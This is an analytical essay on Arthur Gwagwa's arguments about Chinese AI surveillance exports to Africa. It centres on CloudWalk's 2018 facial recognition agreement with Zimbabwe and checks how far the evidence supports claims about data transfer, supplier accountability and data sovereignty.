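# Arthur Gwagwa on Chinese AI and surveillance exports to Africa

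## What Gwagwa and Garbe argued in 2018

Chinese companies sell African governments surveillance technology ranging from street cameras to facial recognition software. Since the late 2010s, researchers have argued over how these sales affect politics in the buying countries. They usually call the danger digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor or control people in order to keep power. Arthur Gwagwa and Lisa Garbe gave an early warning in December 2018 in *Exporting Repression?*, a short article for the Net Politics blog of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. Their main example was an agreement to bring facial recognition from CloudWalk, a company in Guangzhou, China, to Zimbabwe's capital, Harare. In their account, the company could use African faces to improve its software, and the government would get a new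 way to monitor its population.

Gwagwa was then a senior fellow at Strathmore University Law School in Kenya. He is a lawyer with qualifications in Zimbabwe and in England and Wales, and the article grew out of work he had been doing for some time. According to CIPESA's *Arthur Gwagwa* (2016), a profile by an African internet-policy organisation, he was already comparing how Djibouti, Kenya, Zimbabwe, Zambia and Swaziland controlled information, and how norms and technology reached them from China, Russia and Iran. (He later began a doctorate in philosophy in the Netherlands and declared an interest in Zimbabwe's presidency, as Jeke reported in *Meet 2028 presidential aspirant Arthur Gwagwa*.)

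Garbe, a political scientist, was a research associate at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, where she studied who owns African internet companies. Internet shutdowns accompanied almost a third of national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Freyburg and Garbe (2018) argued in *Blocking the Bottleneck* that a government's ability to order a shutdown depends on its relationship with internet providers. The idea that a company's ownership affects what a government can do with its network is close to the idea in *Exporting Repression?* that a surveillance supplier's nationality matters.

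### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. Jili (2022) describes the steps in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*. The software finds a face in an image, then rotates, scales and aligns it so that every face is in the same position. It turns the result into a numerical template, compares that with the templates in a database, and scores each comparison for similarity. The software can identify only likely matches, so someone has to decide how high a score must be before the police act on it.

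The software uses training data, here a large set of labelled face images, to learn which measurements distinguish one face from another. If few of those images show dark-skinned people, the software learns less about how their faces differ and tends to give different people similar templates. A threshold that works well on lighter faces will then produce more false matches on darker ones, and a false match can lead the police to the wrong person. If the software instead fails to recognise someone who is in the database, that person can lose access to a service.

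This is why images of African faces are commercially valuable to a company like CloudWalk. A firm that closed the gap would have a better product than its competitors, and Jili thinks closing it would give Chinese companies an edge over Western ones. The Chinese phone maker Transsion also saw the opportunity. Zheng recounts in *Capturing the Face* that Transsion launched cameras tuned for darker skin in Africa in 2018, when it already held over 30 percent of the continent's smartphone market.

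### The argument

Gwagwa and Garbe do not set out their case in steps, but it can fairly take this form:

1. The Chinese state uses AI for surveillance and social control at home. In the region of Xinjiang the authorities collect biometric data such as voice samples and DNA by compulsion, and use AI to identify, profile and track people.
2. China now sells such technology to developing countries, and its companies gain training data from the people who live there.
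3. In many African countries, digital identity systems and data analytics have already outrun the institutions that ought to restrain them.
4. Chinese suppliers are harder to hold to account than Western ones.
5. Therefore, sales of Chinese AI to African governments, and above all to undemocratic ones, call for caution and for safeguards.

Most of the article's African detail falls under premise 3, starting with a success in Rwanda, where an identity card made by the British firm De La Rue lets people obtain birth and marriage certificates online. Gwagwa and Garbe worry that a central biometric database could also be used to discriminate against part of the population, in a country with a history of genocide. Townsend and Gwagwa (2023) return to that history in *Authoritarian Alliances and the Politicking of Data in Africa*, where they point to the national identity cards of Belgian rule,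 which identified members of the group targeted in the 1994 genocide.

Tunisia's government dropped a plan to put an electronic chip in every identity card. The chip would have encrypted some of the holder's data, protecting it from both fraudsters and the authorities. Gwagwa and Garbe present this as the government choosing its own access over its citizens' security, but they don't say how the government reached the decision, so the motive is an inference.

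Their third case is Kenya's presidential election of August 2017, in which, they write, hackers allegedly broke into centrally stored election data and tried to rig the results. The allegation came from Raila Odinga, the opposition candidate, whose alliance published 52 photographed pages of what it said was a log from the electoral commission's server. Within weeks of the vote, Moses Karanja and Nick Skelsey examined the log line by line in *Kenyan Elections and Alleged Hacking*, a post from CIPIT, the technology law centre at Gwagwa's own university, Strathmore. They found that the supposed break-in through a murdered official's account was a failed login dated five days before the election. The "algorithm" said to have fixed an 11-point gap between the candidates matched routine commands that check a database's version and licence. Someone had also altered the log before it was published.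 Karanja and Skelsey concluded that the log did not prove hacking, but added that nobody could rule hacking out without access to the commission's systems.

Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the election anyway, citing irregularities and illegalities, notably in the transmission of results. Odinga boycotted the repeat election in October, and the incumbent, Uhuru Kenyatta, won it with 98 percent of the vote (Passanti and Pommerolle 2023). The example supports premise 3, because expensive election technology did not settle who had won, but it is much weaker evidence that central storage let hackers in.

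No Chinese company appears in any of these cases, which is odd in an article about China. The Rwandan supplier was British and the Kenyan one French. If the danger lies in weak institutions, it exists whoever sells the equipment, so premise 3 gives no reason to single out one country's firms. Premise 1 does not give one either. Police practice in Xinjiang is good evidence of what the technology can do, but an African government could do the same with cameras from elsewhere. The specifically Chinese part of the argument therefore depends on the training data in premise 2 and the claim about accountability in premise 4, so those two premises deserve the closest check.

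The remedies follow from premises 3 and 4. Gwagwa and Garbe note that fewer than 20 percent of African countries had by then signed up to frameworks such as the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cyber security and personal data, which has since come into force. They want civil society and lawmakers to press for safeguards around large AI investments. They also want the international initiatives that already assess the human rights records of telephone operators in Africa, such as Vodafone and Etisalat, to start monitoring Chinese software companies such as CloudWalk. Etisalat is a company from the United Arab Emirates, so they are assuming that outside monitoring can reach a firm based in an autocracy, which is a little hard to reconcile with premise 4.

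### What the evidence in the article supports

Gwagwa and Garbe pose a question in their title but do not answer it. They warn of "potentially severe political consequences" and call the exports a cause for concern, but the only AI-enabled repression they describe took place in Xinjiang. They name no African harmed by a Chinese system. They could hardly have shown that the Zimbabwe sale led to repression, since the agreement was recent and accounts of what came of it conflict.

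Such a link is hard to establish even when the surveillance is obvious. Musodza, Hove and Saki, three researchers writing in the Zimbabwe Independent, describe how Zimbabwe's home affairs minister tried to discredit two women from the opposition who said that suspected state agents had abducted and tortured them. At a press conference he presented what he claimed was location data from their phones, so by his own account the state had used surveillance in a political dispute. The researchers found no evidence of whether the tools were Chinese.

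Readers are most likely to remember the claim in premise 2 that Beijing "has begun to use developing countries as laboratories" for its surveillance technology. The journalist Amy Hawkins had made almost the same claim in *Foreign Policy* in July 2018, under the title "Beijing's Big Brother Tech Needs African Faces". In the passage reproduced in NextDraft's *Face the Future*, she wrote that China "wants to use developing countries as a laboratory". Five months later, Gwagwa and Garbe described this ambition as a practice that had already begun. The CloudWalk agreement does not quite justify the change, because an agreement is evidence of a plan, and they give no evidence that any company had yet trained a system on African faces. The legal scholar Gravett (2020), in *Digital coloniser?*, starts from China's use of African countries as laboratories and argues that it also reinforces their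 governments' authoritarian tendencies.

The sentence also conflates companies with the state. CloudWalk wanted better software, but that does not mean "Beijing" was running an experiment. Jili, who does not defend these sales, writes that there is no robust evidence that the Chinese state and private firms intended or coordinated a joint effort. Jili still thinks that supplying the technology makes unwarranted surveillance worse where legal checks are weak, and this more modest claim is enough to support Gwagwa and Garbe's conclusion.

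Gwagwa and Garbe also write that "similar deals" had been signed in Angola and Ethiopia, but the support for this is thin. When Townsend and Gwagwa repeated the claim in 2023, they added the word "ostensibly" and cited two sources. One was the 2018 article itself. The other was a Human Rights Watch report on the monitoring of telephone and internet users in Ethiopia, published in March 2014, more than four years before *Exporting Repression?*. The only source they cited for Angola was therefore the 2018 article. Neither source establishes that either country exchanged facial data for software, and it would be wise to leave both off any list of such deals until someone produces a contract or an official announcement.

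To support premise 3, Gwagwa and Garbe quote a 2018 paper on election technology by Nic Cheeseman, Gabrielle Lynch and Justin Willis, which describes countries that "lack the political will and institutional framework" for digitisation to work. The quotation suits the Kenyan case well, and extending it to identity cards is reasonable. Townsend and Gwagwa later apply the same words to the spread of AI surveillance, which raises a different problem. Election technology fails when institutions are too weak to run it properly, whereas surveillance technology may do the most harm when a security service runs it very well.

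### Are Chinese suppliers harder to hold to account?

Gwagwa and Garbe claim only that there "might at least be some way" of holding many Western companies to account (premise 4). One of their two examples is OT-Morpho, the French firm that managed Kenya's results system. They write that the company agreed to an external audit after Odinga complained to the French government.

Reports from the time make the audit look less impressive. The Guardian Nigeria's *Audit shows no hacking of Kenya vote system* (2017) reports that OT-Morpho's chief operating officer announced that an audit, done with help from outside security experts, had found no manipulation of data. The company added that it was willing to take part in another external audit under the electoral commission. But its own statement, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *OT-Morpho threatens to sue for "fake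 allegations" on interfering with election equipment*, calls the audits "internal". The accused company had cleared itself, with some outside help. Public pressure did get a response, but Kenyans had little means of checking it.

Better support for the premise came later from the same firm, renamed IDEMIA, which agreed in 2018 to supply equipment for Kenya's digital identity scheme. Two Kenyan organisations and a French one then used a 2017 French law that obliges large companies in France to manage the human rights risks of their business. They served formal notices in January 2021 and April 2022, and went to court in Paris in July 2022. Mediation followed, and IDEMIA agreed to a stronger plan for preventing abuse. Kenya Human Rights Commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements* reports that the parties reached no agreement on the risk that a digital identity system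 would exclude people, and quotes the commission's legal officer calling the outcome "still far from what we hoped for". The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) dates the settlement to 2023 and counts only one other like it. Still, Kenyans could bring a claim in the supplier's home country under the French law, which gives Zimbabweans no such claim against CloudWalk.

In April 2019, members of Kenya's National Assembly also voted to bar Idemia for at least ten years over irregular payments connected with the 2017 election, according to The EastAfrican's *Kenyan MPs vote to block French firm Idemia from the country* (2019). A year later, a High Court judge quashed a parliamentary committee's recommendations against Idemia's election contracts, holding that only a court could decide such a matter, as The Star reported in *PAC faulted in IEBC dispute with French firm* (2020). The episode shows little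 about how French and Chinese suppliers differ, since a parliament could try to expel a Chinese firm in the same way. Holding either to account depends on whether the buying country has a parliament and courts willing to act.

The second example in the article is Google, whose employees were protesting in 2018 against a censored search engine for the Chinese market. Later events supported Gwagwa and Garbe's argument. In July 2019 a Google vice-president told a United States Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project, as Harding (2019) reported in *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*. Staff pressure was probably not the only cause, since senators were also pressing the company. Google was also dropping its own product, and it had a famous name and a vocal workforce, which companies that sell interception equipment to security services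 tend to lack.

Circles is such a company, and the most awkward case for the premise. It sells systems that exploit weaknesses in SS7, a set of rules from 1975 for exchanging calls between telephone networks. SS7 has no built-in check on who is sending a command, so anyone with access can tell a subscriber's home network that the subscriber is roaming abroad, then track the phone and intercept its calls and texts without touching the phone or leaving an obvious trace on it. Circles is an affiliate of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware.

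Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group, scanned the internet for firewalls whose names contained a web domain linked to Circles. Their report, *Running in Circles* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2020), identified 25 governments as likely customers, including Zimbabwe, Zambia and Kenya. They found three systems in Zimbabwe. One was visible as early as November 2013, and another appeared in March 2018 and was still running in December 2020. Zambia had one, visible for a week in early 2018, but the researchers could not tell which agency operated it. The scans could detect a system but could not show whom it was used to track.

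Gwagwa and Garbe do not define "Western supplier", and whether the term covers Israel, and therefore Circles, is debatable. But Circles was not Chinese, and the kinds of pressure they describe did little to expose what it sold. A Zimbabwean who feared interception in 2018 could put no more pressure on Circles than on CloudWalk, and arguably less, because the CloudWalk agreement was public. Marczak and colleagues judge that the industry's self-regulation has not curbed the abuse of its products.

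Still, Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) attributes most of the country's advanced foreign surveillance technology to Beijing. Musodza, Hove and Saki also mention Circles, but the Chinese deals particularly worry them because the terms are secret and include no democratic conditions. Chinese companies do face some outside pressure. The United States imposed sanctions on CloudWalk in 2021 and cited the Zimbabwe agreement as one of its reasons.

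A narrower version of premise 4 holds. Some Western suppliers are easier to hold to account because their home countries have laws that foreigners can use, or because their staff and the press can embarrass them. These methods are slow and don't reach the more secretive firms. Of the cases here, only the Google protest ended a project, and that project was a search engine for China. The call for caution and safeguards does not depend on the premise, because weak institutions justify it for any supplier. A policy that applied it only to Chinese firms would not have covered Circles.

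## What is known about the CloudWalk agreement with Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's government certainly signed an agreement with CloudWalk, but no public evidence establishes that it ever sent the company its citizens' facial data. Some CloudWalk terminals probably reached the country's borders, but nobody has shown that they worked, and the cameras on Harare's streets in 2026 seem to come from other suppliers. Accounts of CloudWalk in Zimbabwe often don't separate the agreement from the claims that the government sent the data and used the company's system to watch people.

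### The agreement

CloudWalk and the Zimbabwean government signed a framework agreement at the company's headquarters in Guangzhou on 26 March 2018. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, reported the date two days later and said senior Zimbabwean officials attended. In its own announcement, summarised in Marbridge Daily's *CloudWalk to Provide AI Tech and Equipment for Zimbabwe's Finance, Security Industries* (2018), CloudWalk presented the project as a test for exporting Chinese AI.

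Two published dates for the agreement are wrong. Townsend and Gwagwa's research note dates it to 2017, a year too early. Masau (2019), in *Chinese tech revolution comes to Zim*, an article for the state-owned Herald, says the two sides reached it during President Emmerson Mnangagwa's state visit to China in April 2018, but the signing came before that visit. The mistake is understandable because CloudWalk sent its statement to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, only on 12 April, when the visit was recent.

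Under the agreement, CloudWalk would help Zimbabwe set up a national database of faces. It would also supply facial recognition for financial services and for security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*. RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe* lists the equipment: a biometrics platform with a recognition engine, data-analysis software, infrared cameras and face-scanning stations. These details come from the company and the press, not a published contract. Framework agreements usually leave prices, quantities and delivery dates to later contracts, so this one is poor evidence of what CloudWalk delivered.

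CloudWalk was "lucky" to win the order on the recommendation of the Guangzhou city government, Yao Zhiqiang, a director at the company's research centre in Chongqing, told the Global Times, as Identity Week reported. Yao added that the Zimbabweans had come with a plan that covered infrastructure and biology as well as facial recognition. So Chinese officials did promote the sale, though the ones Yao credited worked for a city rather than for the central government. The buyers also seem to have been keen. Christopher Mutsvangwa, an adviser to Mnangagwa and a former ambassador to China, said that Zimbabwe had approached the Chinese.

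Mutsvangwa presented the project to the public as a convenience that would move passengers through the borders faster and one day let people buy groceries or pay for electricity by scanning their faces. Musodza, Hove and Saki wrote in the Zimbabwe Independent in 2022 that the government also cited national security and quicker immigration checks at airports. They argued that this description hid a countrywide programme meant mainly for security and law enforcement.

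Parliament does not appear to have approved the agreement. MISA Zimbabwe, the Zimbabwean branch of a regional media-freedom organisation, argued in *Facial recognition technology and privacy rights* (2018) that the constitution required Parliament to approve such agreements, and urged Parliament to examine this one. Travers reports in *Algorithmic Coloniality* (2024) that the government completed the deal without parliamentary approval or public consultation.

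### Did Zimbabwe send faces to CloudWalk?

The two sides almost certainly planned a transfer of facial data. Yao said that African and Asian faces differ in bone structure and features as well as colour, and that adapting the software would take a lot of data. Quartz's 2018 article *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* refers to millions of faces that Harare "will share" with the company, and MISA Zimbabwe also described the handover as still to come.

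The most official account is a US Treasury statement of 16 December 2021, *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*. It says the agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from a new surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China, so that the company could improve its software's performance across skin colours. It does not say that Zimbabwe sent any images.

Its version also differs from Yao's on where the images would come from. If they were to come from the new network, Zimbabwe had none to send until the cameras were running. Yao spoke of a database from the government, which might have been ready much sooner. Without the contract, it is impossible to tell which version is right or whether the agreement provided for both.

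The US Treasury put CloudWalk on a list of companies that it links to China's military and surveillance industries. Its main stated reason was that CloudWalk had developed software to track Uyghurs and Tibetans. The listing bars Americans from trading in the company's shares. CloudWalk was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. Neither measure stops CloudWalk from doing business with Zimbabwe.

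The best evidence of what had happened comes from CloudWalk itself and dates from early in the project. In May 2018 the company was training its software on data it had collected itself while it waited for a database from Zimbabwe's government, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. Uncertainty before that year's election was affecting the project, and the next stage depended on Zimbabwe building better camera and data networks. CloudWalk may also have been able to make some progress without the database, because its cameras use structured light, which, as Zheng explains, captures the depth and contours of a face rather than its colour.

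Many later reports treat the transfer as complete but add little evidence. Often the headline presents it as fact when the article does not. Techzim's *Zimbabwe Government Is Sending Our Faces To China* describes the transfer as a provision of the deal. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, from June 2022, begins by saying that the company is "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters, meaning that it did not yet have one. By January 2023 Global Voices was writing that CloudWalk was "already harvesting the data of millions of Zimbabweans", but it did not explain when or how the government had handed the data over. Even Gwagwa and Garbe, who worried in 2018 about how CloudWalk "uses and stores Zimbabweans' faces", seem to assume that the company already had the images.

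In an essay of January 2026, Zheng traced the claim to its key source, Yao's interview with the Global Times. The interview is no longer on the newspaper's website and survives only in the Internet Archive. Zheng thinks it was probably removed because of worries about privacy in Zimbabwe and pressure from the United States. Biometric Update summarised Yao's remarks at the time, and according to that summary the company was still waiting for the data. Neither the interview nor its deletion therefore confirms that the transfer took place. Zheng is inconsistent on this point, however, and elsewhere in the essay cites two press reports from 2018 and writes that the agreement led to the "mass collection of profiling data of Zimbabweans".

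Musodza, Hove and Saki give a different ending, in which the agreement stalled when the government learned that the facial data would go to China to improve CloudWalk's product, and asked for a discount. They describe this as reported and name no witness, so it deserves some caution. It does fit the company's position in May 2018 and the lack of any later sign of delivery. If true, it would also mean that Zimbabwean officials understood the value of the facial data quite well, contrary to the usual account.

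Public evidence shows only a plan for the transfer, so Zimbabwe is not a proven case of Chinese software being trained on African faces. The transfer could still have happened quietly, since neither side had much reason to announce it.

### The voter roll

In the 2023 version of the claim, the data came from the 2018 voter registration. That registration did take place, and it gave Zimbabweans good reasons for distrust that had nothing to do with CloudWalk.

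To register for the July 2018 election, Zimbabweans had to give a photograph, fingerprints, their identity number and their home address. Opposition parties and civil society groups had asked for biometric registration, hoping to clear the roll of "ghost" voters. In *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench*, published by Global Voices, Gwagwa wrote that some citizens thought the electoral commission was gathering personal details by which they "could easily be tracked down". He also cited two cases of alleged interference, one involving data on the commission's servers and the other secrecy about the ballot paper's security features.

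On polling day, officials asked only for ordinary identity cards and checked nobody's face or fingerprints. The next day, agents of the ruling party, ZANU-PF, went door to door and wrote down the serial numbers on people's registration slips. One community group reported that the agents had told some voters to hand over the numbers so that the party could find out how they had voted. The biometric system had become a means of intimidating voters who had registration slips and believed the threat.

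The article tells this story alongside CloudWalk's but does not show that the company supplied the registration system or received data from it. Gwagwa's quoted comments do not mention CloudWalk. The commission had chosen another company, Ipsidy, for the fingerprint-matching system. In May 2018, MISA Zimbabwe asked whether the government, if it gave voters' photographs to the Chinese, could justify doing so. Four years later, Biometric Update wrote that CloudWalk had offered the partnership as a way to make voting more trustworthy. The descriptions from spring 2018 do not mention that purpose and are about finance, transport and security.

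Even proof that Zimbabwe sent photographs to CloudWalk would not show that they came from the voter roll, because the state also held photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The voter photographs would have suited CloudWalk, since they were recent, covered millions of adults and were linked to names. But showing that they were the source would require more direct evidence, such as a record of the electoral commission releasing them. Some voters became suspicious when ZANU-PF sent them targeted text messages. The messages are a reason to ask whether the party had obtained the roll, but they are not evidence that CloudWalk received it.

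### Was the system put to use?

Mutsvangwa said that Zimbabwe had received facial recognition terminals from CloudWalk as a donation and was installing them at border posts and other points of entry. Masau's article reporting this appeared in October 2019, but the passage must date from 2018, because Masau writes that Zimbabwe signed the agreement "in April this year". It is therefore evidence that some equipment arrived soon after the signing, rather than of progress a year and a half later. That evidence rests on one official's word and doesn't show whether the terminals were ever in operation.

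A face scanner at a Zimbabwean border post could have come from either CloudWalk or Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker. Mutsvangwa signed a separate memorandum with Hikvision in June 2018, and Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control* reports that Hikvision, too, was donating facial recognition technology for borders and airports. In 2023, Global Voices named Hikvision when it described what was already working at airports and borders. Hikvision was also the government's partner in a pilot "smart city" project in Mutare, near the border with Mozambique.

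Huawei worked mainly on networks and data centres, though Travers says it also installed cameras in Harare and Bulawayo with Hikvision. In March 2020 Zimbabwean journalists reported that Huawei had received US$20 million to begin a national grid of facial recognition cameras, out of a planned US$100 million over five years. Travers notes that Huawei disputed this. Global Voices repeats the figures as fact and adds that CloudWalk and Hikvision would supply the recognition technology under the same deal.

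Some of Zimbabwe's facial recognition equipment came from Japan. On 16 December 2021, the day of the Treasury's statement on CloudWalk, Japan gave Zimbabwe's police a package of equipment worth about US$3.6 million. The Embassy of Japan in Zimbabwe's *Handover of cybersecurity equipment to assist Zimbabwe Republic Police* (2021) lists facial recognition systems among the contents, all made by a Japanese company. In August 2024, Travel News reported that a system at Harare's airport was matching travellers' faces against civil registry, police and immigration data. The report is good evidence that facial recognition is in use in Zimbabwe, but it does not link the airport system to the terminals of 2018.

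Travers has made the most detailed study of how the government uses such technology. Travers interviewed six Zimbabwean experts and surveyed four more in February and March 2023, and also did desk research. The experts included human rights lawyers and advocates, engineers and a surveillance researcher. They identified three groups of targets: opposition politicians, civil society leaders, and citizens who express political views on social media. One said the ruling clique also watches its rivals inside ZANU-PF.

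Travers also cites earlier research which found that crime in the centres of Harare and Bulawayo was no worse than elsewhere when the cameras went up there, and that court records showed no public conviction based on the cameras. Travers infers that their purpose is political.

The placement of cameras in city centres and the absence of convictions are weaker evidence of political surveillance than they seem. One of Travers's informants said that the areas with the most serious crime lack the electricity and internet connections that cameras need, which is an innocent reason for putting cameras in city centres. The absence of convictions is equally consistent with political surveillance and with cameras that do not work, and Travers concedes that reports conflict on how far the networks operate. The informants are well placed to know whom the state watches, and several said that their communications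 had been intercepted or that they had received warnings. But interception is a different technology, and their experience of it does not show that anyone was identified by face.

Travers also goes too far in treating it as virtually certain that the state used its camera network against the opposition activists abducted in May 2020. The home affairs minister's supposed evidence was phone and car location data, not face matches.

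The attribution to CloudWalk becomes more specific as others repeat it. Travers's informants discussed Hikvision and CloudWalk sensors together. Zheng's essay describes the same people as targets of "CloudWalk-powered surveillance cameras". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Huawei and Cloudwalk accused of selling technology used to surveil journalists* repeats a similar charge from an Inside Climate News investigation and properly labels it an accusation. It is quite possible that Zimbabwe's security services have used CloudWalk's equipment against government critics, but no one has yet documented a case.

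### The cameras of 2026

Zimbabwe did eventually get a large working camera network, separate from CloudWalk's. According to Business Times' *Cabinet approves TelOne’s traffic management system*, the Cabinet approved a traffic system from TelOne, the state-owned telecoms company, in June 2025. The information minister called the system "home-grown" and traced it to a trial in 2020. allAfrica reported that TelOne was designing it with the Harare Institute of Technology and that the first money was to come from the state's Mutapa Investment Fund.

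The plans went beyond traffic from the start. They included facial recognition as well as number-plate recognition, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Embraces Smart City Technology to Tame Traffic Offences*, and Bulawayo24 lists crowd monitoring and loitering detection among the intended uses. By August 2026 the government was calling the project the "Smart Traffic and Crime Management System", according to allAfrica's *2 Million Violations Recorded By Harare Traffic Cameras* (2026).

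The home affairs minister, Kazembe Kazembe, said that in November 2026 the system covered 20 sites in Harare and was recording about 40,000 traffic violations a day (*Smart traffic cameras to spread to highways and residential areas*, The Zimbabwean, 2026). He promised more cameras on highways and "where people live", but gave no date.

These figures show that the cameras can read number plates, but they are not evidence that the police are matching faces. According to NewsDay's *Zimbabwe is installing AI traffic cameras. Here is how they actually work*, a camera detects an offence and sends the record to a police command centre, where an officer checks the plate against the vehicle registry before the system issues a fine. At 40,000 violations a day, even one-minute checks would occupy more than 80 officers for a full shift, so either the checks are very quick or many violations go unpunished.

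CITE, a news outlet in Bulawayo, reports in *Zim’s AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns* that cameras capable of facial recognition are in street lights and parking zones in Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls. But the police system was still limited to Harare in late October, when Gatsi (2026) wrote in *Police roll out smart traffic system at 20 Harare spots* that other cities would follow. The cameras in the other cities therefore probably belong to other schemes. NewsDay mentions municipal schemes, including one that Bulawayo runs through a private company and the city's parking office.

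NewsDay names Huawei and Hikvision as the main suppliers of Zimbabwe's public surveillance. It says local firms such as Global Sun Tech provide traffic-light controls and software, and it does not list CloudWalk. "Home-grown" may fairly describe the design and integration, but it would be misleading if it implied that the cameras were also Zimbabwean.

In 2018 Zimbabwe had no law on sending personal data abroad, as MISA Zimbabwe pointed out, so a transfer to CloudWalk would have broken no specific rule. The Cyber and Data Protection Act of 2021 generally requires written consent before anyone processes biometric data, and allows transfers abroad only if the receiving country protects the data adequately or an exception applies. The consent rule also has exceptions, including one for national security, and the government defended the CloudWalk agreement on national security grounds. Critics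 quoted by NewsDay say the Act lacks the independent oversight needed to stop officials from using traffic cameras to watch political gatherings.

No statute expressly authorises surveillance of public spaces, according to CITE, and section 57 of the constitution protects privacy. Courteney Mukoyi, who directs the Justice Court Foundation, told CITE that cameras to catch speeding drivers at intersections may be a proportionate limit on that right, but nationwide facial recognition may not be. Mukoyi also said the public does not yet know how the state will store data from the new cameras, who will have access to it, or what the government has agreed with its Chinese suppliers.

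## Gwagwa's later work on who controls African data

In 2018 Gwagwa and Garbe wanted CloudWalk to be more open about how it used and stored Zimbabweans' facial data, a demand the company could meet while still keeping the data. By 2023 Gwagwa was asking more broadly who has power over such data and who can hold them accountable. Much of the debate on this question uses the term "data sovereignty", the claim that a state or people should control data about its population. The 2018 article does not use the term, and it would be a mistake to read the later theory into it.

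Gwagwa developed the argument with Beverley Townsend, a South African researcher at the University of York in England who works on the law and ethics of data. They published an essay on the website of the journal *Global Policy* in May 2023 and their research note on authoritarian alliances that September. Both are short, and neither reports new fieldwork. The note is mainly about how people lose control of their data, and the essay is about what control would have to mean.

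### How people lose control of their data

In the note, Townsend and Gwagwa argue that foreign actors engage in regulatory arbitrage, arranging their dealings so that the weaker of two sets of rules applies. A company that would struggle to collect millions of face images lawfully in one country can collect them in another that has no law against it. The opportunity grows as African governments adopt biometric identity systems covering whole populations. Townsend and Gwagwa cite reports of mass biometric collection in 23 African countries, mostly with inadequate safeguards.

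Zimbabwe fits this account only in part. In 2018 it had no law on sending personal data abroad, but arbitrage also means that the foreign actor chose the country for its weak rules, and Townsend and Gwagwa give no example of a company that did so. Zimbabwe seems to have made the first approach, and CloudWalk would have wanted images of African faces even if the law had been strict. Weak rules probably made the agreement easier without being the reason for it. Much of the weakness must also lie in enforcement rather than a lack of legislation, since Townsend and Gwagwa report that data protection laws were spreading faster in Africa than in any other region.

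Their next concern is that a government may gather data to improve services or public safety and then use it for politics. It can do this without a foreign company's involvement. Citing earlier work by the researcher Pauwels, they write that ruling governments have used biometric data in manipulative election campaigns, and warn that footage from city and border cameras could be used the same way. Something similar happened in Zimbabwe's 2018 election, when ruling-party agents used voters' registration slips to frighten them.

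Townsend and Gwagwa also point out that several African countries inherited laws that permit surveillance and let the state punish legitimate conduct in the name of public order, national security or morality. They do not name any of these laws, so it is hard to check how much the laws still matter. Travers describes a similar continuity in Zimbabwe, where the British watched people they saw as threats to colonial rule, and the independent state's security agencies later watched opponents and journalists. Ending Chinese sales would not remove such laws and practices.

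Townsend and Gwagwa admit that academic research on all this is limited, and blame secrecy, logistical problems and a shortage of local researchers trained to combine different methods. They leave four questions open:

1. Where and how do data and surveillance technologies serve or compromise privacy in Africa?
2. How does this harm groups and individuals?
3. Which past and present influences shape the harm?
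4. How could constitutional protections work in a digital age?

The first two are requests for evidence that a reader would want before accepting the note's warnings, so it is better to treat the note as a research agenda than as a set of findings.

One study they propose would compare countries without data protection laws, such as Libya, Sudan and South Sudan, with countries that have them, such as South Africa, Ghana and Kenya. The effect of the law would be hard to isolate, because the first three countries have also had civil wars. Following a single country before and after it passed a law would be more informative, and Zimbabwe, which passed its Act in 2021, would be a reasonable choice.

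### When governments claim sovereignty

In their essay *Re-imagining Africa’s sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world*, Gwagwa and Townsend argue that both China and the United States dominate Africa's digital affairs. China's hold on data infrastructure makes it a gatekeeper for important social and political decisions. American technology companies shape public life in African countries from far away, and their size keeps local firms out of the market.

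African governments have responded by calling for digital sovereignty, which extends the claim over data to infrastructure and rules. Many also favour data localisation, which requires data to be stored in the country it comes from. Gwagwa and Townsend think these claims are legitimate but open to abuse, because a government can invoke sovereignty or national security to justify collecting data on its citizens outside any democratic control. They consider countries with poor human rights records, such as Zimbabwe and Angola, particularly susceptible to this abuse. Utrecht University, where Gwagwa was then a doctoral candidate, published a summary, *A manifesto for African digital sovereignty*, that omits this warning and therefore half of the argument.

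Their alternative is a "relational" idea of self-determination, taken from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. On this view, self-determination depends on whether a people's relations with others are free of domination, and whether everyone in those relations has a part in the institutions that regulate them. On the ordinary view, a people governs itself if outsiders leave it alone, but that isn't really possible because countries and people constantly affect one another.

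Domination here means being subject to someone's power to interfere in your affairs without having to answer for it, whether or not they ever use that power. A government that could search every citizen's face without oversight would dominate its citizens even if it had never run a search. This definition is useful in a field where proof of misuse is scarce, because one can criticise an arrangement without first finding a victim. For the same reason, a finding of domination is not evidence that anyone has been harmed.

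Gwagwa and Townsend discuss Young in one sentence and an endnote. The sentence is about individuals, while their conclusion is about "African peoples". The difference matters because a country could free itself from foreign domination while its government went on dominating the people who live there. Gwagwa and Townsend's criticism of African leaders makes sense only if non-domination has to hold for both peoples and individuals, and they should have said so.

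Gwagwa and Townsend's main example is the national data centre at Diamniadio in Senegal. Mandira Bagwandeen, a political scientist at Stellenbosch University, describes it in an essay for a Georgetown University series on Chinese technology in Africa. Huawei built the centre for $18.2 million, with a loan from China's Export-Import Bank. It opened in June 2021 (Gwagwa and Townsend date the opening a year later), and President Macky Sall told his government to move all state data there, including data on servers abroad. The head of the state's digital agency said it would help Senegal to "better control its destiny".

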